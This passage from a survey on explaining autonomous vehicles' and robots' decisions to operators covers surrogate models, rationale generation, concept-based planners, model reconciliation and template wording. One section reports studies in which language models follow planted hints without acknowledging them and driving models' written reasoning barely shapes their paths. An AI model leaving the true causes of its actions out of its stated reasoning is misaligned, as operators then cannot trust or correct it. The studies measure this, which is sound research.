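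A further problem is deciding which of the surrogate's inputs to name. Gavriilidis and colleagues compared the tree's own path with Shapley values, a method from game theory that measures how far each input moved a prediction from the model's average prediction. In the case that produced a false explanation, the tree had used the type of progress, the current objective and whether the objective had changed, but the Shapley values attributed the prediction only to the current objective. In another case, the tree could recognise a survey from the type of progress alone, but the Shapley values also attributed the prediction to the other two inputs. The team's software writes its sentences from the Shapley values, so an operator may read a reason that differs from the path the tree took.

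### Generating what a person would have said

Rationale generation starts from people's explanations. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) aimed to explain a machine's action as if a person had performed it, and noted that the explanation need not reflect how the machine decided. The term "rationale", which they adopted in later work, therefore means a sentence a person might offer, not the internal states that led to the action.

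They tested their method on *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river full of floating logs. Twelve people thought aloud while they played, which gave 225 moves paired with explanations. The researchers wrote a grammar that could produce similar sentences for any position in the game. They trained a neural network, of a type then common in machine translation, to turn a position and a move into a sentence. On positions it had not seen, the network produced a sentence of the right type 69% to 80% of the time, depending on how crowded the board was. Always choosing the most common type would have been right 17% to 20% of the time.

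"Right" here means that the sentence matched what the grammar would have produced, and so roughly what the players would have said. The score measures plausibility, as does the satisfaction study that followed, in which 53 people ranked three robots that acted identically. They preferred the robot that gave these explanations to the one that only announced its moves, and they liked the one that displayed numbers least.

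Two years later, *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) replaced the grammar with real speech from 60 players, who explained more than 2,000 moves. The team trained two generators. One received only the 7-by-7 patch of squares around the frog, because a learning agent can play the game well with a limited view. The other received the whole board, and its explanations included more about what was coming next.

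When 65 people compared the two, they clearly preferred the whole-board version.

| Question | Patch around the frog | Whole board |
|---|---|---|
| Which makes you more confident in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had made a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want after an unexpected but correct action? | 18 | 45 |

The favoured generator had more information than the agent would have needed. If an agent with the limited view made the same moves, the popular explanation could cite a log that the agent had no means of detecting. The study could not have revealed this, because human players made the moves in its videos and there was no agent whose reasons could be checked. People also wanted the richer explanation from a robot that had just made a mistake, which is worrying because a wrong reason can do the most harm then.

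Ehsan and colleagues say the method gives up an accurate view of the agent's decision in exchange for speed and a natural manner, and that deeper explanations may have to supplement it. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2019), Riedl, a member of the team, asks when it is appropriate to explain one black box with another. He argues that non-expert operators mostly want a remedy when something goes wrong, and that finding one begins with learning whether the cause was a faulty sensor, a faulty motor, an incomplete model or something else.

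Rationale generation is poorly suited to revealing that a system acted on a false perception. Its training examples come from players who could see the board correctly, so they include no explanations like "my sensor reported a car that was not there". If a rover swerves around a phantom obstacle, the method will produce what a sensible person would say about avoiding an obstacle. Large language models can now write such sentences without a specially collected set of examples, but they have the same limitation if their only information is the situation and the action. Rationale generation is the weakest of the five methods for someone deciding whether to abort a mission.

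### Routing the decision through named concepts

These methods all leave the controller unchanged, but researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional modified it. Their concept-wrapper network (CW-Net), published in *Nature* in September 2026, routes a neural planner's decisions through named concepts, such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle".

A learned planner first compresses what the sensors detect, x, into a set of internal numbers, f(x), and its final part, g, turns those numbers into a path for the car, y. CW-Net puts a concept classifier, k, between them. In outline:

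- ordinary planner: y = g(f(x))
- CW-Net: c = k(f(x)), and then y = g′(c)

Here c is a list of scores, one for each named concept, and g′ is a final part that takes the concepts as input. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, from MIT News, reports that the team trained the classifier on 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts, and trained the whole module to mimic the original planner's decisions. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's own account, reports that CW-Net's driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1%.

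The formula shows why there is better reason to consider this explanation faithful than a surrogate's. The car displays c, and g′ computes the path from c, so an error in c changes where the car goes. A surrogate runs beside the controller and can be wrong without affecting the drive. This advantage applies only when the car is driving with CW-Net. If the original planner is in control, the concepts describe a close imitation of that planner.

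The team ran CW-Net in a Motional test car with a safety driver at the wheel, on a private track and, according to Tomov, on public roads around Las Vegas. They used an early experimental planner with known gaps that the explanations could reveal.

In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The driver assumed the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", which meant the planner was reacting to a vehicle that wasn't there. The driver could now expect the car to stop this way even without a cone.

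In another test, the car repeatedly stopped as it approached a cyclist. The display showed that the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and that a separate emergency system was stopping the car at the last moment. The driver had reasonably assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account, and became more careful around the cyclist after seeing the display.

This second case also shows the limit of CW-Net's faithfulness. The concepts revealed what the planner was ignoring, but they could not show the real cause of the stop, because the emergency system is outside the planner. Finding that cause took further analysis. Luckcuck and colleagues advise routing all of a robot's information through the components that decide and explain. To follow this advice, an interface for this car would have to report the emergency system's interventions along with the planner's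 concepts.

The track tests involved very few people, so the team also ran larger online studies with real driving situations from Las Vegas. According to MIT News, the explanations significantly improved participants' ability to predict what the car would do. Prediction is useful to measure because an operator can drop a wrong belief, such as the one about the cone, without replacing it with a correct one.

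A decision can depend on a concept whose label is wrong. In the traffic cone example, the car stopped because the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" was high, so the explanation gave a real cause of the stop even though there was no stopped vehicle.

A builder can find out how often the classifier is wrong by comparing its output with labelled scenes. When it is wrong, an operator who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" as a report about the road is misled. The same message can still be accurate every time as a report of what the planner is acting on. The interface has to make clear which of the two it is showing, so "The planner is responding to a stopped vehicle" is a safer message than "There is a stopped vehicle ahead".

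A concept's name can also mislead the operator in a less visible way. The classifier's training encourages each score to follow its label, but g′ can still use the score for something other than what its name suggests. If "approaching stopped vehicle" tends to rise in any scene where cars usually stop, g′ can use it as a general signal to stop. The score would then be the true cause of the stop, but its name would mislead the operator about the reason. Similarly, a cause that has no concept of its own can affect the path only through the concepts that do exist. Removing the cone showed that the cone was not responsible, but not what had raised the score. To find that out, an engineer would have to change other features of the scene one at a time and see when the score falls.

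CW-Net also requires more of the builder than the other methods do, because a module must be inserted into the middle of the vehicle's control software. An interface team that buys that software as a closed product cannot do this.

### Reading a language model's stated reasoning

Some systems already produce reasons in words. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, software agents do it before they act, and newer models for robots and cars write text before they output a movement. An interface can show that text to the operator with almost no extra engineering.

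Researchers usually cannot see what caused a decision, which makes it hard to check whether the text includes the cause. They therefore add a possible cause themselves, by giving a model a multiple-choice question with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model's answer follows the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

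In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models mentioned the hints in their reasoning ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models were least likely to mention hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer, at 35.5%. A developer's training method predicted how often a model mentioned the hints better than the model's size did.

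The exact percentages depend on the classification method. Young notes that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and they hardly agreed on individual cases involving hints about an expert's opinion. The broad conclusion still holds, since even the best model left out the planted cause in about one case in ten.

Operators may learn less than these figures suggest, because many interfaces show only the final answer and not the longer reasoning before it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which the same models had chosen the wrong option that the hint pointed to, and searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the hint.

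| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The rate at which answers omitted something in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of the 819 answers in this set from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, contained a word related to the hint. Even DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, whose reasoning was the most open in the earlier test, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in 92.5% of cases. An operator who read only that model's answers would usually not learn about the hint.

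The word search probably counts some coincidental matches, because its list includes ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" and the reasoning runs to thousands of words. It also misses paraphrases. Some models may have picked the wrong option without any help from the hint, in which case they had nothing to acknowledge. The test also used exam questions, while an agent that spends hours on a computer task has many more influences on each step, and a planted hint tests only one of them. Builders should still log the reasoning and let operators open it, since the answer alone often leaves out the cause.

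**Driving models.** The path a driving model produces may not depend on its written reasoning. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, describes some models that produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without the path explicitly depending on the text. Written reasoning is also too slow for real-time driving, which gives developers a reason to shorten or bypass it.

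Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this directly on four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They had each model write its reasoning about a scene, edited that reasoning, and then had the model produce a path from the edited text and the same camera images. For example, they might change a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian on a crossing to say that the way is clear and there is no need to stop. In other edits, they swapped in a decision from a different scene, replaced the text with meaningless filler, or deleted it.

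A model might react to any change in wording, so the team also gave it a paraphrase with the same meaning. For each scene s and edit T, they calculated

Δ(s) = D(path after edit T, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path)

where D is the distance between two paths. The result is the part of the change that comes from meaning. They then compared it with how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. Across the models and benchmarks, changing the meaning of the reasoning moved the path only a little by comparison.

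Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so it sets a demanding standard. One could also argue that the models did the right thing, since a car that ignores a false sentence and relies on its cameras is safer than one that follows the sentence. But if the car would have taken much the same path whatever the sentence was, the sentence was not the reason for the path, and an operator should not treat it as one.

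In a second test, the team used image-editing software to erase the object listed as important in a model's output, such as a stopped truck, and reran the model on the altered images. People checked the edits, because a leftover shadow or brake-light glow could reveal the erased vehicle. From the two tests, Manalu and colleagues concluded that the reasoning these models present is only weakly coupled to how they drive.

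The models have a related weakness in their knowledge of causes. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what is visible in a scene from what matters. When a car crosses a junction on a green light, the light is a cause of its motion. A pedestrian waiting by the crossing is not a cause but would become one by stepping out, and a parked car on the far side is irrelevant. Of 13 models that answered questions about such scenes, the best was right 70.6% of the time and four did worse than chance. Models that answered better did not drive more accurately when the researchers changed the scene.

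That lack of correlation comes from a small number of models, so it cannot rule out a modest link. A model could also do well on the benchmark, which tests whether it can identify the causes in a scene, and still misreport the causes of its own decisions. But a model that cannot tell a relevant pedestrian from an irrelevant parked car is unlikely to give operators good reasons for braking.

A robot's written reasoning can strongly affect its actions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tests DeepThinkVLA, a robot-control model that reasons in plain text. Corrupting the robot's instruction lowered its success rate. Replacing the model's reasoning with the text it had written for the correct instruction then recovered 47.8 percentage points of the loss. Wrong text made the robot perform worse.

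For this model, the reasoning affects the decision, so an operator could correct the robot by editing the reasoning text. This is also a risk, because a mistaken edit would change what the robot does too. The text may still be an incomplete explanation, because the instruction and the camera images also affect the action, and the text may leave out what they contributed.

A builder can measure how much a model depends on its reasoning without editing any text. *Fast ECoT* (2025) does this by stopping a robot's reasoning after each step and making the model output an action at once. If the early action is far from the final one, the later steps mattered. If the two nearly match, the robot had in effect settled on its movement before it wrote the rest. Actions produced with no reasoning at all scored notably low on this measure of dependence, which suggests that the model could often do without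 the text. The researchers think this is probably because they built it from an earlier model that acted without reasoning.

Developers have also begun to train for faithfulness. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) rewards a driving model equally for an accurate path, the right format, and reasoning that a separate critic model scores as faithful. The researchers trained the model on scenes from the United States and evaluated it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Another language model judged the faithfulness of the results, so the measurement is subject to that judge's blind spots, and a driving model may learn to write whatever its critic scores highly. The editing test of Manalu and colleagues avoids this problem because it examines the path and does not require judging the text.

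The editing test's result for one model does not carry over to other models, or even to a new version of the same model. Two of the four driving models that Manalu and colleagues tested have the same architecture and differ only in their last stage of training, so comparing them isolates the effect of that stage. A company that updates its model makes the same kind of change, so it should repeat the test before operators see the new version's reasoning.

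## Choosing which reasons to give

However a system obtains its rationale, it is usually too long to read while supervising a vehicle. The small goal tree for the spiralling vehicle produced seven reasons for one manoeuvre, and a language model's reasoning can run to thousands of words. The explanation generator has to leave most of this out, and its choice matters because operators cannot question reasons they are not shown.

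### Fewer reasons or less detail

A builder can shorten an explanation by giving fewer reasons, which lowers its completeness, or by saying less about each reason, which lowers its soundness. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) borrows both terms from formal logic. It defines completeness as how much of the underlying system an explanation describes, and soundness as how truthful each part of the explanation is about that system.

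They tested the two qualities on a program that recommends music. It chose artists by finding 15 listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs by combining the predictions of 100 decision trees that used features such as tempo and loudness. Seventeen people with no background in computer science each listened to up to eight recommended songs and received one of four sets of explanations on paper.

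| Version | Explanation of the song | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | A sample of the 100 real trees | All 15 similar listeners, the program's confidence, an overview of the whole process |
| Medium soundness, medium completeness | One tree trained to imitate the 100 | 10 similar listeners, the program's confidence |
| High soundness, low completeness | A sample of the 100 real trees | 5 similar listeners |
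| Low soundness, high completeness | A tree with a single feature, trained to imitate the 100 | All 15 similar listeners, the program's confidence, an overview of the whole process |

After each song, a researcher asked why the program had recommended it. The team scored each person's mental model by subtracting the number of incorrect statements they made about the program from the number of correct ones, then converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

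Most readers of the medium version scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected it to be the best compromise. Three of the top four scores came from people with the fullest version. Completeness seemed to help more than soundness. People with the two most complete versions named more features that the program used (5.5 on average, against 4.3) and fewer that it did not (4.6 against 6.3). Detailed explanations of songs without the surrounding information produced some of the worst mental models.

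Readers of the version with low soundness and high completeness found the explanations well worth the effort, but they gave the three lowest ratings of trust in them. One could not understand why loudness kept appearing in the sheets as a reason. This reader was right to be suspicious, because the single-feature tree was a surrogate for a program that weighed many features at once.

People also fill gaps in explanations with their own assumptions. Every participant at some point assumed that the program used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although every version included a full list of its inputs. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations so that one corrects what readers might wrongly infer from the other. For the underwater vehicle, "It is probably doing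 a GPS fix" could lead an operator to assume that the system has ruled out a buoyancy fault. If it has not checked for one, it should add a short sentence to tell the operator.

Kulesza and colleagues' study had only four or five people per version, so it is better at showing how explanations go wrong than at measuring by how much. Its participants were also only listening to recommended songs, so they had less at stake than someone operating a vehicle.

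### Short reasons for specialists

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues tested the same trade-off with 21 people who work on software for underwater vehicles, including operators and engineers. Each participant watched videos of three missions in which an operator questions MIRIAM, with one of three versions of its answers. When the operator asked about the spiral, the brief version gave both candidate reasons in a few words each, such as "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix". The full version added details, such as where the fix was happening and that it would improve the survey data. The third version gave only the more likely reason, with its details.

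After each video, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the explanations had increased their understanding of how the vehicles work and what the vehicles were doing.

| Version | How the vehicles work | What they were doing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reasons, few words | 5.57 | 6.14 | 5.86 |
| Both reasons, full detail | 5.05 | 5.57 | 5.31 |
| One reason, full detail | 4.81 | 5.19 | 5.00 |

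The brief version scored significantly higher than the other two on every measure in the table, and those two did not differ significantly from each other. People also rated the brief answers most worth reading, but that difference was not significant.

In one mission, new data changed the most likely reason between the operator's first question and the second. People who had seen all the candidate reasons already knew that the eventual answer was possible, while those who had seen only one watched the system replace it with another, and their ratings of how well they understood the vehicle's actions fell more. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that seeing the reason change may also explain why the single-reason group trusted the vehicle least (68%, against 72% for the brief version and 77% for the full one), though the differences in trust were not significant.

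Updating the answer was right, but the first answer had left out the alternative. If a display has room for only one reason, a few extra words such as "one other cause is possible" would prepare the operator for a correction.

The single-reason group did improve in one respect, as its ratings for how the vehicles work rose from mission to mission and ended as the highest of the three groups. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that giving one reason at a time might suit less urgent settings, where an operator can learn gradually. But the rise could come from the type of question, because everyone watched the missions in the same order, and the last one contained a "why not?" question while the others contained "why?" questions.

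Each group had only seven people, so if one participant had rated everything two points higher, the group's average would have risen by 0.29, about half the gap between the brief and full versions. The researchers also pooled the ratings from all three missions, so each group's results contain three sets of ratings from the same seven people. If the tests treated those sets as independent, they overstated the certainty of the result.

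The ratings also measure only whether people felt they understood, so an operator who confidently misunderstood the vehicle could give a 7. Kulesza and colleagues instead checked what people said against how the program worked.

Kulesza and colleagues found that the fullest explanations produced the best mental models, but Chiyah Garcia and colleagues found that specialists did better with less detail. The specialists had rated their own knowledge of underwater vehicles above 6 out of 7 beforehand, so they may already have known what a GPS fix is for. "Soundness" also has a different meaning in each study. The brief answers about the vehicle were true but left out details, while the single-feature tree misrepresented how the program chose songs.

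A builder who has to shorten a message for specialists should trim the wording of each reason before dropping any, and keep every remaining reason true. For example, "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix" is a safe shortening, but "The vehicle always surfaces before a survey" will mislead an operator who plans two surveys side by side.

### Matching the explanation to what the operator needs to know

A builder can also save space by answering only one kind of question. *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation* (Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of explanation in a study of 21 people from the robotics industry and universities, 18 of whom were familiar or very familiar with autonomous vehicles. Participants watched recordings of simulated marine vehicles and answered three-option multiple-choice questions about events at set moments.

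The paper illustrates three types of explanation with a vessel called Alpha. A causal explanation is that Alpha is returning to its starting point because it has visited all its survey waypoints. A contrastive explanation covers why it is not still surveying. A counterfactual explanation is that Alpha would start the survey again from its first point if someone cancelled the return.

Causal explanations led to the most correct answers overall, but not for every type of question.

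| What the question was about | Causal | Contrastive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's internal state, such as sensor readings | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| Positions, landmarks and nearby objects | 47% | 78% | 77% |
| The reasons for the vehicle's decisions | 100% | 76% | 55% |
| All questions | 76% | 70% | 60% |

Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, but that is a weak baseline because the participants had also watched the video. The study had no group that watched the video without explanations, so it cannot show how much the explanations helped.

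The causal explanations appeared automatically as captions, while participants had to select a question to see the other two kinds. The poor result for causal explanations on positions may therefore have little to do with their being causal. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that the captions left people too little time to take in the spatial details. Selecting a question may also have made people pay closer attention to the reply.

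Some of the percentages come from very few answers. The percentages are consistent with about 63 answers for each kind of explanation, or three per person, and the 36% works out as 4 correct out of 11. The mix of questions also varied between conditions. Weighting the three types of question equally changes the overall scores to 72% for causal, 64% for contrastive and 62% for counterfactual explanations, so the gap between the last two almost disappears.

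When an operator asks a question, its wording usually determines which kind of explanation to give. The study is more relevant to messages the system sends unprompted. A short causal message is a reasonable default when the vehicle changes its behaviour, since people answered every question about decisions correctly after reading one. The chart may be a better way to show where the vehicle is and what is near it.

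### Leaving out what the operator already knows

A reason that one operator needs can be unnecessary for another. *Model reconciliation* addresses this by comparing the system's model of a task with the operator's and explaining only the differences that make the plan look strange to the operator. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for automated planners.

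In their definition, a model contains the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions with their preconditions, effects and costs. Let R be the robot's model and H the operator's. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan does not work there, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The robot's plan π* is the best one in its own model:

C(π*, R) = C*(R)

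The operator finds the plan puzzling when it does not look like the best one from their side:

C(π*, H) > C*(H)

An explanation is a set of changes, E, that turns H into an updated model H′. Each change adds a fact that R contains and H lacks, or removes one that H contains and R does not. The explanation is complete if the robot's plan is now the best one for the operator too:

C(π*, H′) = C*(H′)

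The *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest E that makes the plan look optimal. "Complete" has a narrower meaning here than in the music study, because the explanation may leave out any number of facts about the system.

Suppose the underwater vehicle has to survey Area 2 and uses the five-step plan from earlier: travel there, surface, take a GPS fix, dive and survey. The plan uses 40% of the battery. The operator's model lacks three facts: the survey needs an accurate position estimate, travelling under water makes the estimate inaccurate, and surfacing lets the vehicle send stored data ashore. The operator therefore expects the vehicle to travel and then survey, which would use only 25% of the battery, and the trip to the surface looks unnecessary.

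| What the system tells the operator | Cheapest plan in the operator's updated model | Battery used |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Travel, survey | 25% |
| Surfacing lets the vehicle send data | Travel, survey | 25% |
| The survey needs an accurate position | Travel, survey | 25% |
| Travelling makes the position inaccurate | Travel, survey | 25% |
| The survey needs an accurate position, and travelling makes it inaccurate | Travel, surface, GPS fix, dive, survey | 40% |

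The smallest sufficient explanation combines two facts: "Travelling makes the vehicle's position inaccurate, and the survey needs an accurate one." An operator told only what the survey needs will assume that the position is still accurate when the vehicle arrives, while one told only that travelling makes it inaccurate will see no reason to correct it. The system leaves out the fact about sending data, which is true but does not help. If the operator already knows what the survey needs, the first fact is enough.

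To find the smallest explanation, the software starts from the operator's model and tries single changes, then combinations of two, and so on. After each attempt, it checks whether the robot's plan is the best one under the changed model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) also describes the task as a search over the model information the system could provide.

How many of the differences between the robot's model and the human's an explanation can leave out varies by problem. Chakraborti and colleagues made artificial "human" models by randomly deleting facts from the robot's model in three standard planning problems. In two of them, the models differed in ten ways, and the smallest explanations contained one to three changes. In the third, the models differed in five ways, and the smallest explanations contained four or five.

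The search can also be slow, because ten differences allow 1,024 combinations, and checking each one may require solving a planning problem. In stacking problems with toy blocks, the search took from 2 to 19 seconds with three differences, and from 48 seconds to almost two hours with ten. A faster approximation usually gave explanations of the same size but no longer guaranteed that the plan would look optimal. An interface for live supervision would need either the approximation or explanations prepared before the mission.

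A minimal explanation can also stop working when the operator learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Its tucking action also makes it crouch. A person who knows none of this sees no need for the tucking, but telling them that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to correct that. If they later discover that moving also requires crouching, the plan looks wrong again, because they expect a separate crouching action. The *minimally monotonic explanation* avoids this by giving the smallest set of changes that keeps the plan optimal whichever of the remaining differences the person learns about later. For Fetch, it tells the person that moving requires crouching and that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch.

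#### When the operator's model is unknown

All of this assumes that the system knows the operator's model and that this model has the same format as the system's own. Chakraborti and colleagues state this assumption and note that a real system would have to learn the operator's model, which is a separate and difficult problem.

The table shows what happens when the system wrongly believes that the operator knows what the survey needs. It explains only that travelling makes the position inaccurate, so the operator still thinks that the vehicle should go straight to the survey. The explanation is true and faithful to the vehicle's model, but it does not answer the operator's question. When the system is unsure what the operator knows, also stating what the survey needs adds only a few words.

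The method also assumes that people plan as well as the software does. An operator can check that five steps are necessary but cannot compare thousands of possible schedules for a fleet, so even with the right facts they may not see why the plan is the best one. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), an empirical follow-up under the same main title, acknowledges that people's abilities and preferences are hard to capture, and that using a model of the user well is still a challenge even when one exists.

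The shortest explanation may not be the best one either. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that several explanations may tie for the shortest, and that users value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. Chakraborti and colleagues' algorithm can give each change its own penalty, so a builder could set higher penalties for unfamiliar facts. Someone would still have to find out which facts operators consider unfamiliar.

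The changes also go in one direction, towards the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues note that without this requirement, the system could invent convenient facts. But if the robot's model is wrong, the system will present its mistake to a well-informed operator as a correction. The operator therefore needs a way to reject a change and correct the robot.

The system has less to guess if it waits for the operator's question. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* recognizes that the user and the system may have different models, but its method starts from the user's question. "Why not go straight to the survey?" shows which plan the operator expected, so the system can test that plan without first estimating everything the operator believes. Reconciliation is more useful when the system has to explain something before anyone asks.

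### Letting the operator adjust the account

Operators can also choose the amount of information themselves. In 2016, Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, in *Verbalization*, described how a robot could turn a journey into words at different levels of detail. They worked with CoBots, wheeled robots that carry objects and escort visitors around buildings at Carnegie Mellon University. A person can adjust the robot's account in three ways:

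| Dimension | What it controls | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | The vocabulary | Map coordinates; angles, distances and times; left and right turns; rooms and corridors |
| Locality | The part of the journey | The whole route; one building or floor; the area around one place |
| Specificity | The number of details | A general picture; a summary for each floor; every stretch of the route |

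The software first chooses the vocabulary and labels the route with it. It then removes the parts outside the chosen area, divides the rest into as many segments as the specificity setting requires, and fills in a template for each one. For a trip from a third-floor office to one on the seventh floor, the most detailed account using room names includes every corridor, the lift, a bridge and a kitchen. With distances as the vocabulary, only the seventh floor selected and the lowest specificity, the account becomes "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

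Rosenthal and colleagues generated accounts of 24 routes at every combination of settings. Detailed accounts averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and general pictures averaged 10 to 18. Summaries were almost as short as general pictures, partly because half of the routes stayed on one floor, where a summary and a general picture have the same text.

These accounts describe what the robot did but don't give its reasons. Selvaraj (2017), in *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language*, illustrates the difference with a robot that arrived by a certain street. Naming the street is a description, and adding that it was the shortest way is an explanation. An operator may need both, because they can't ask why a vehicle surfaced unless they know that it did.

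The dimensions are useful beyond office corridors. Zhu, Perera and colleagues developed a similar system for a humanoid robot working in a kitchen (*Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*). *I Can Tell What I am Doing* uses a language model instead of fixed templates to narrate a robot's sensor data and actions, and reports that the narration made recovery from failures more efficient.

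#### What "shorter" means

People say "shorter" or "just the part near the elevator" and rarely ask for "lower specificity", so the system has to work out which setting to change. *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (Veloso, 2017) includes a study in which Perera, Selvaraj and colleagues collected such requests from 100 people online, who were asked to imagine that a robot had just arrived at their office. Each person wrote a request for a certain type of account, read an example of the robot's reply, and then wrote a second request for the opposite type. Each person did this 12 times, for a total of 2,400 requests.

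The researchers trained a classifier to sort the requests into six categories, a high and a low setting for each dimension. The best version correctly classified 73% of requests from people who were not in the training data. The labels came from the survey's instructions, which helped keep data costs low but may have made the task easier, since people who were asked how they would get a "briefer version" are likely to use similar words.

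In a demonstration, a user first asks the robot exactly what route it took, and the robot lists each stretch. The user then asks to hear only about an open area, so the software narrows the locality setting and keeps the others. Finally, the user asks for the account in terms of what the robot computed, and the software switches to coordinates. Each request changes the previous account, so the user does not have to specify everything again.

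The classifier did worse when seven people tried it with the robot's replies, identifying the intended change in 46 of 84 exchanges (55%). The reported success rate of 64% also counts eight exchanges in which the classifier missed the intended change but the user was satisfied. In 40 of the 84 exchanges (48%), users judged that the new explanation fully matched what they expected, and in another 12 that it almost did.

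In one failure, a participant told to ask for a shorter description wrote, "Tell me about your whole path." The classifier took this as a request about locality, and the robot extended its account from the area around an elevator to the entire route. The participant was satisfied, apparently because they had misunderstood the instructions. The case still shows how easy it is to confuse length with coverage. "Shorter" could mean fewer details about the whole route or the same detail about less of it.

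For an underwater mission, those two readings can give very different results:

| Setting | Possible account |
|---|---|
| Original | The vehicle travelled to Survey0, surfaced, took a GPS fix, dived and began the survey. |
| Lower specificity | The vehicle travelled to Survey0 and began the survey. |
| Narrower locality | Near Survey0, the vehicle surfaced, took a GPS fix and dived. |

Lowering specificity here removes the one event the operator was likely to wonder about, although it is the natural way to interpret "shorter". CoBot's general picture keeps the start, finish, distance and time, which works for an uneventful journey. For a supervised vehicle, a builder should include any unexpected manoeuvre in the explanation at every setting and cut the routine parts first.

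## Putting the reasons into words

Surface realisation is the step that turns the chosen reasons into sentences, and the method used determines what kinds of mistake can reach the operator. A template copies its figures from the vehicle's data, so it cannot introduce a new number, though its wording may be stiff or incomplete. A language model can describe a situation that nobody wrote a sentence for, but it can also give the wrong speed in a fluent sentence. Several recent systems combine templates with language models.

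### Templates

For the spiralling vehicle, a template for the GPS reason could be "The vehicle is taking a GPS fix at the start of AREA to improve the survey data (LEVEL confidence)." The software fills in AREA and LEVEL from the mission data. The likelihoods below are invented, but the confidence bands come from MIRIAM.

| Slot | Where the value comes from | First answer | After the vehicle reaches the survey area |
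|---|---|---|---|
| AREA | The next survey in the mission plan | Survey0 | Survey0 |
| LEVEL | The likelihood of this reason, sorted into three bands | 55%, so "medium" | 93%, so "high" |

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues chose templates over statistical methods because their customers did not want the wording to vary. These customers included the military and energy-sector operators and technicians, who already work with set vocabulary and standard procedures. In a control room, a new phrase can look like new information. If "taking a GPS fix" becomes "surfacing to update its position", an operator may wonder what has changed. A team can also review a fixed set of sentences before the mission, which is not possible when a model writes them during it.

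Gavriilidis and colleagues say that templates take significant time to develop, do not scale, and work poorly in complex or changing scenarios. The vehicle in their surrogate-model study had six behaviours, and operators ask roughly six kinds of question, so a full set could need 36 templates, not counting shorter versions. Every template also needs a rule for when to use it. The GPS template above fails if the vehicle takes a fix in the middle of a long transit, because there is no survey area to put in the slot, so someone has to foresee that case and write another sentence for it.

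### What language models got right in 2024

Gavriilidis and colleagues tried to avoid this work by training language models on vehicle data. They simulated three kinds of mission, each in four configurations. In the first, a surface vessel surveyed an area; in the second, an underwater vehicle waited for orders to survey; and in the third, two vehicles avoided each other. Whenever a vehicle's state changed, they recorded details such as its speed, heading, next waypoint and active behaviour. A larger model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, then wrote operators' questions and answers for these records, producing 8,051 examples.

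The team trained three models on the examples, each with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It used BLEU, a standard score from 0 to 1, to measure how closely the wording of the models' answers matched the examples. It also measured semantic precision and semantic accuracy, which compare the details in an answer with the vehicle's record.

| Model | Precision before training | Precision after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
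|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Mistral | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Falcon | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Semantic accuracy was at least 0.95 for all three models before training and about 0.98 after. Training greatly changed the style of the answers from Mistral, the best model overall, but barely affected their precision.

The two measures are defined as follows:

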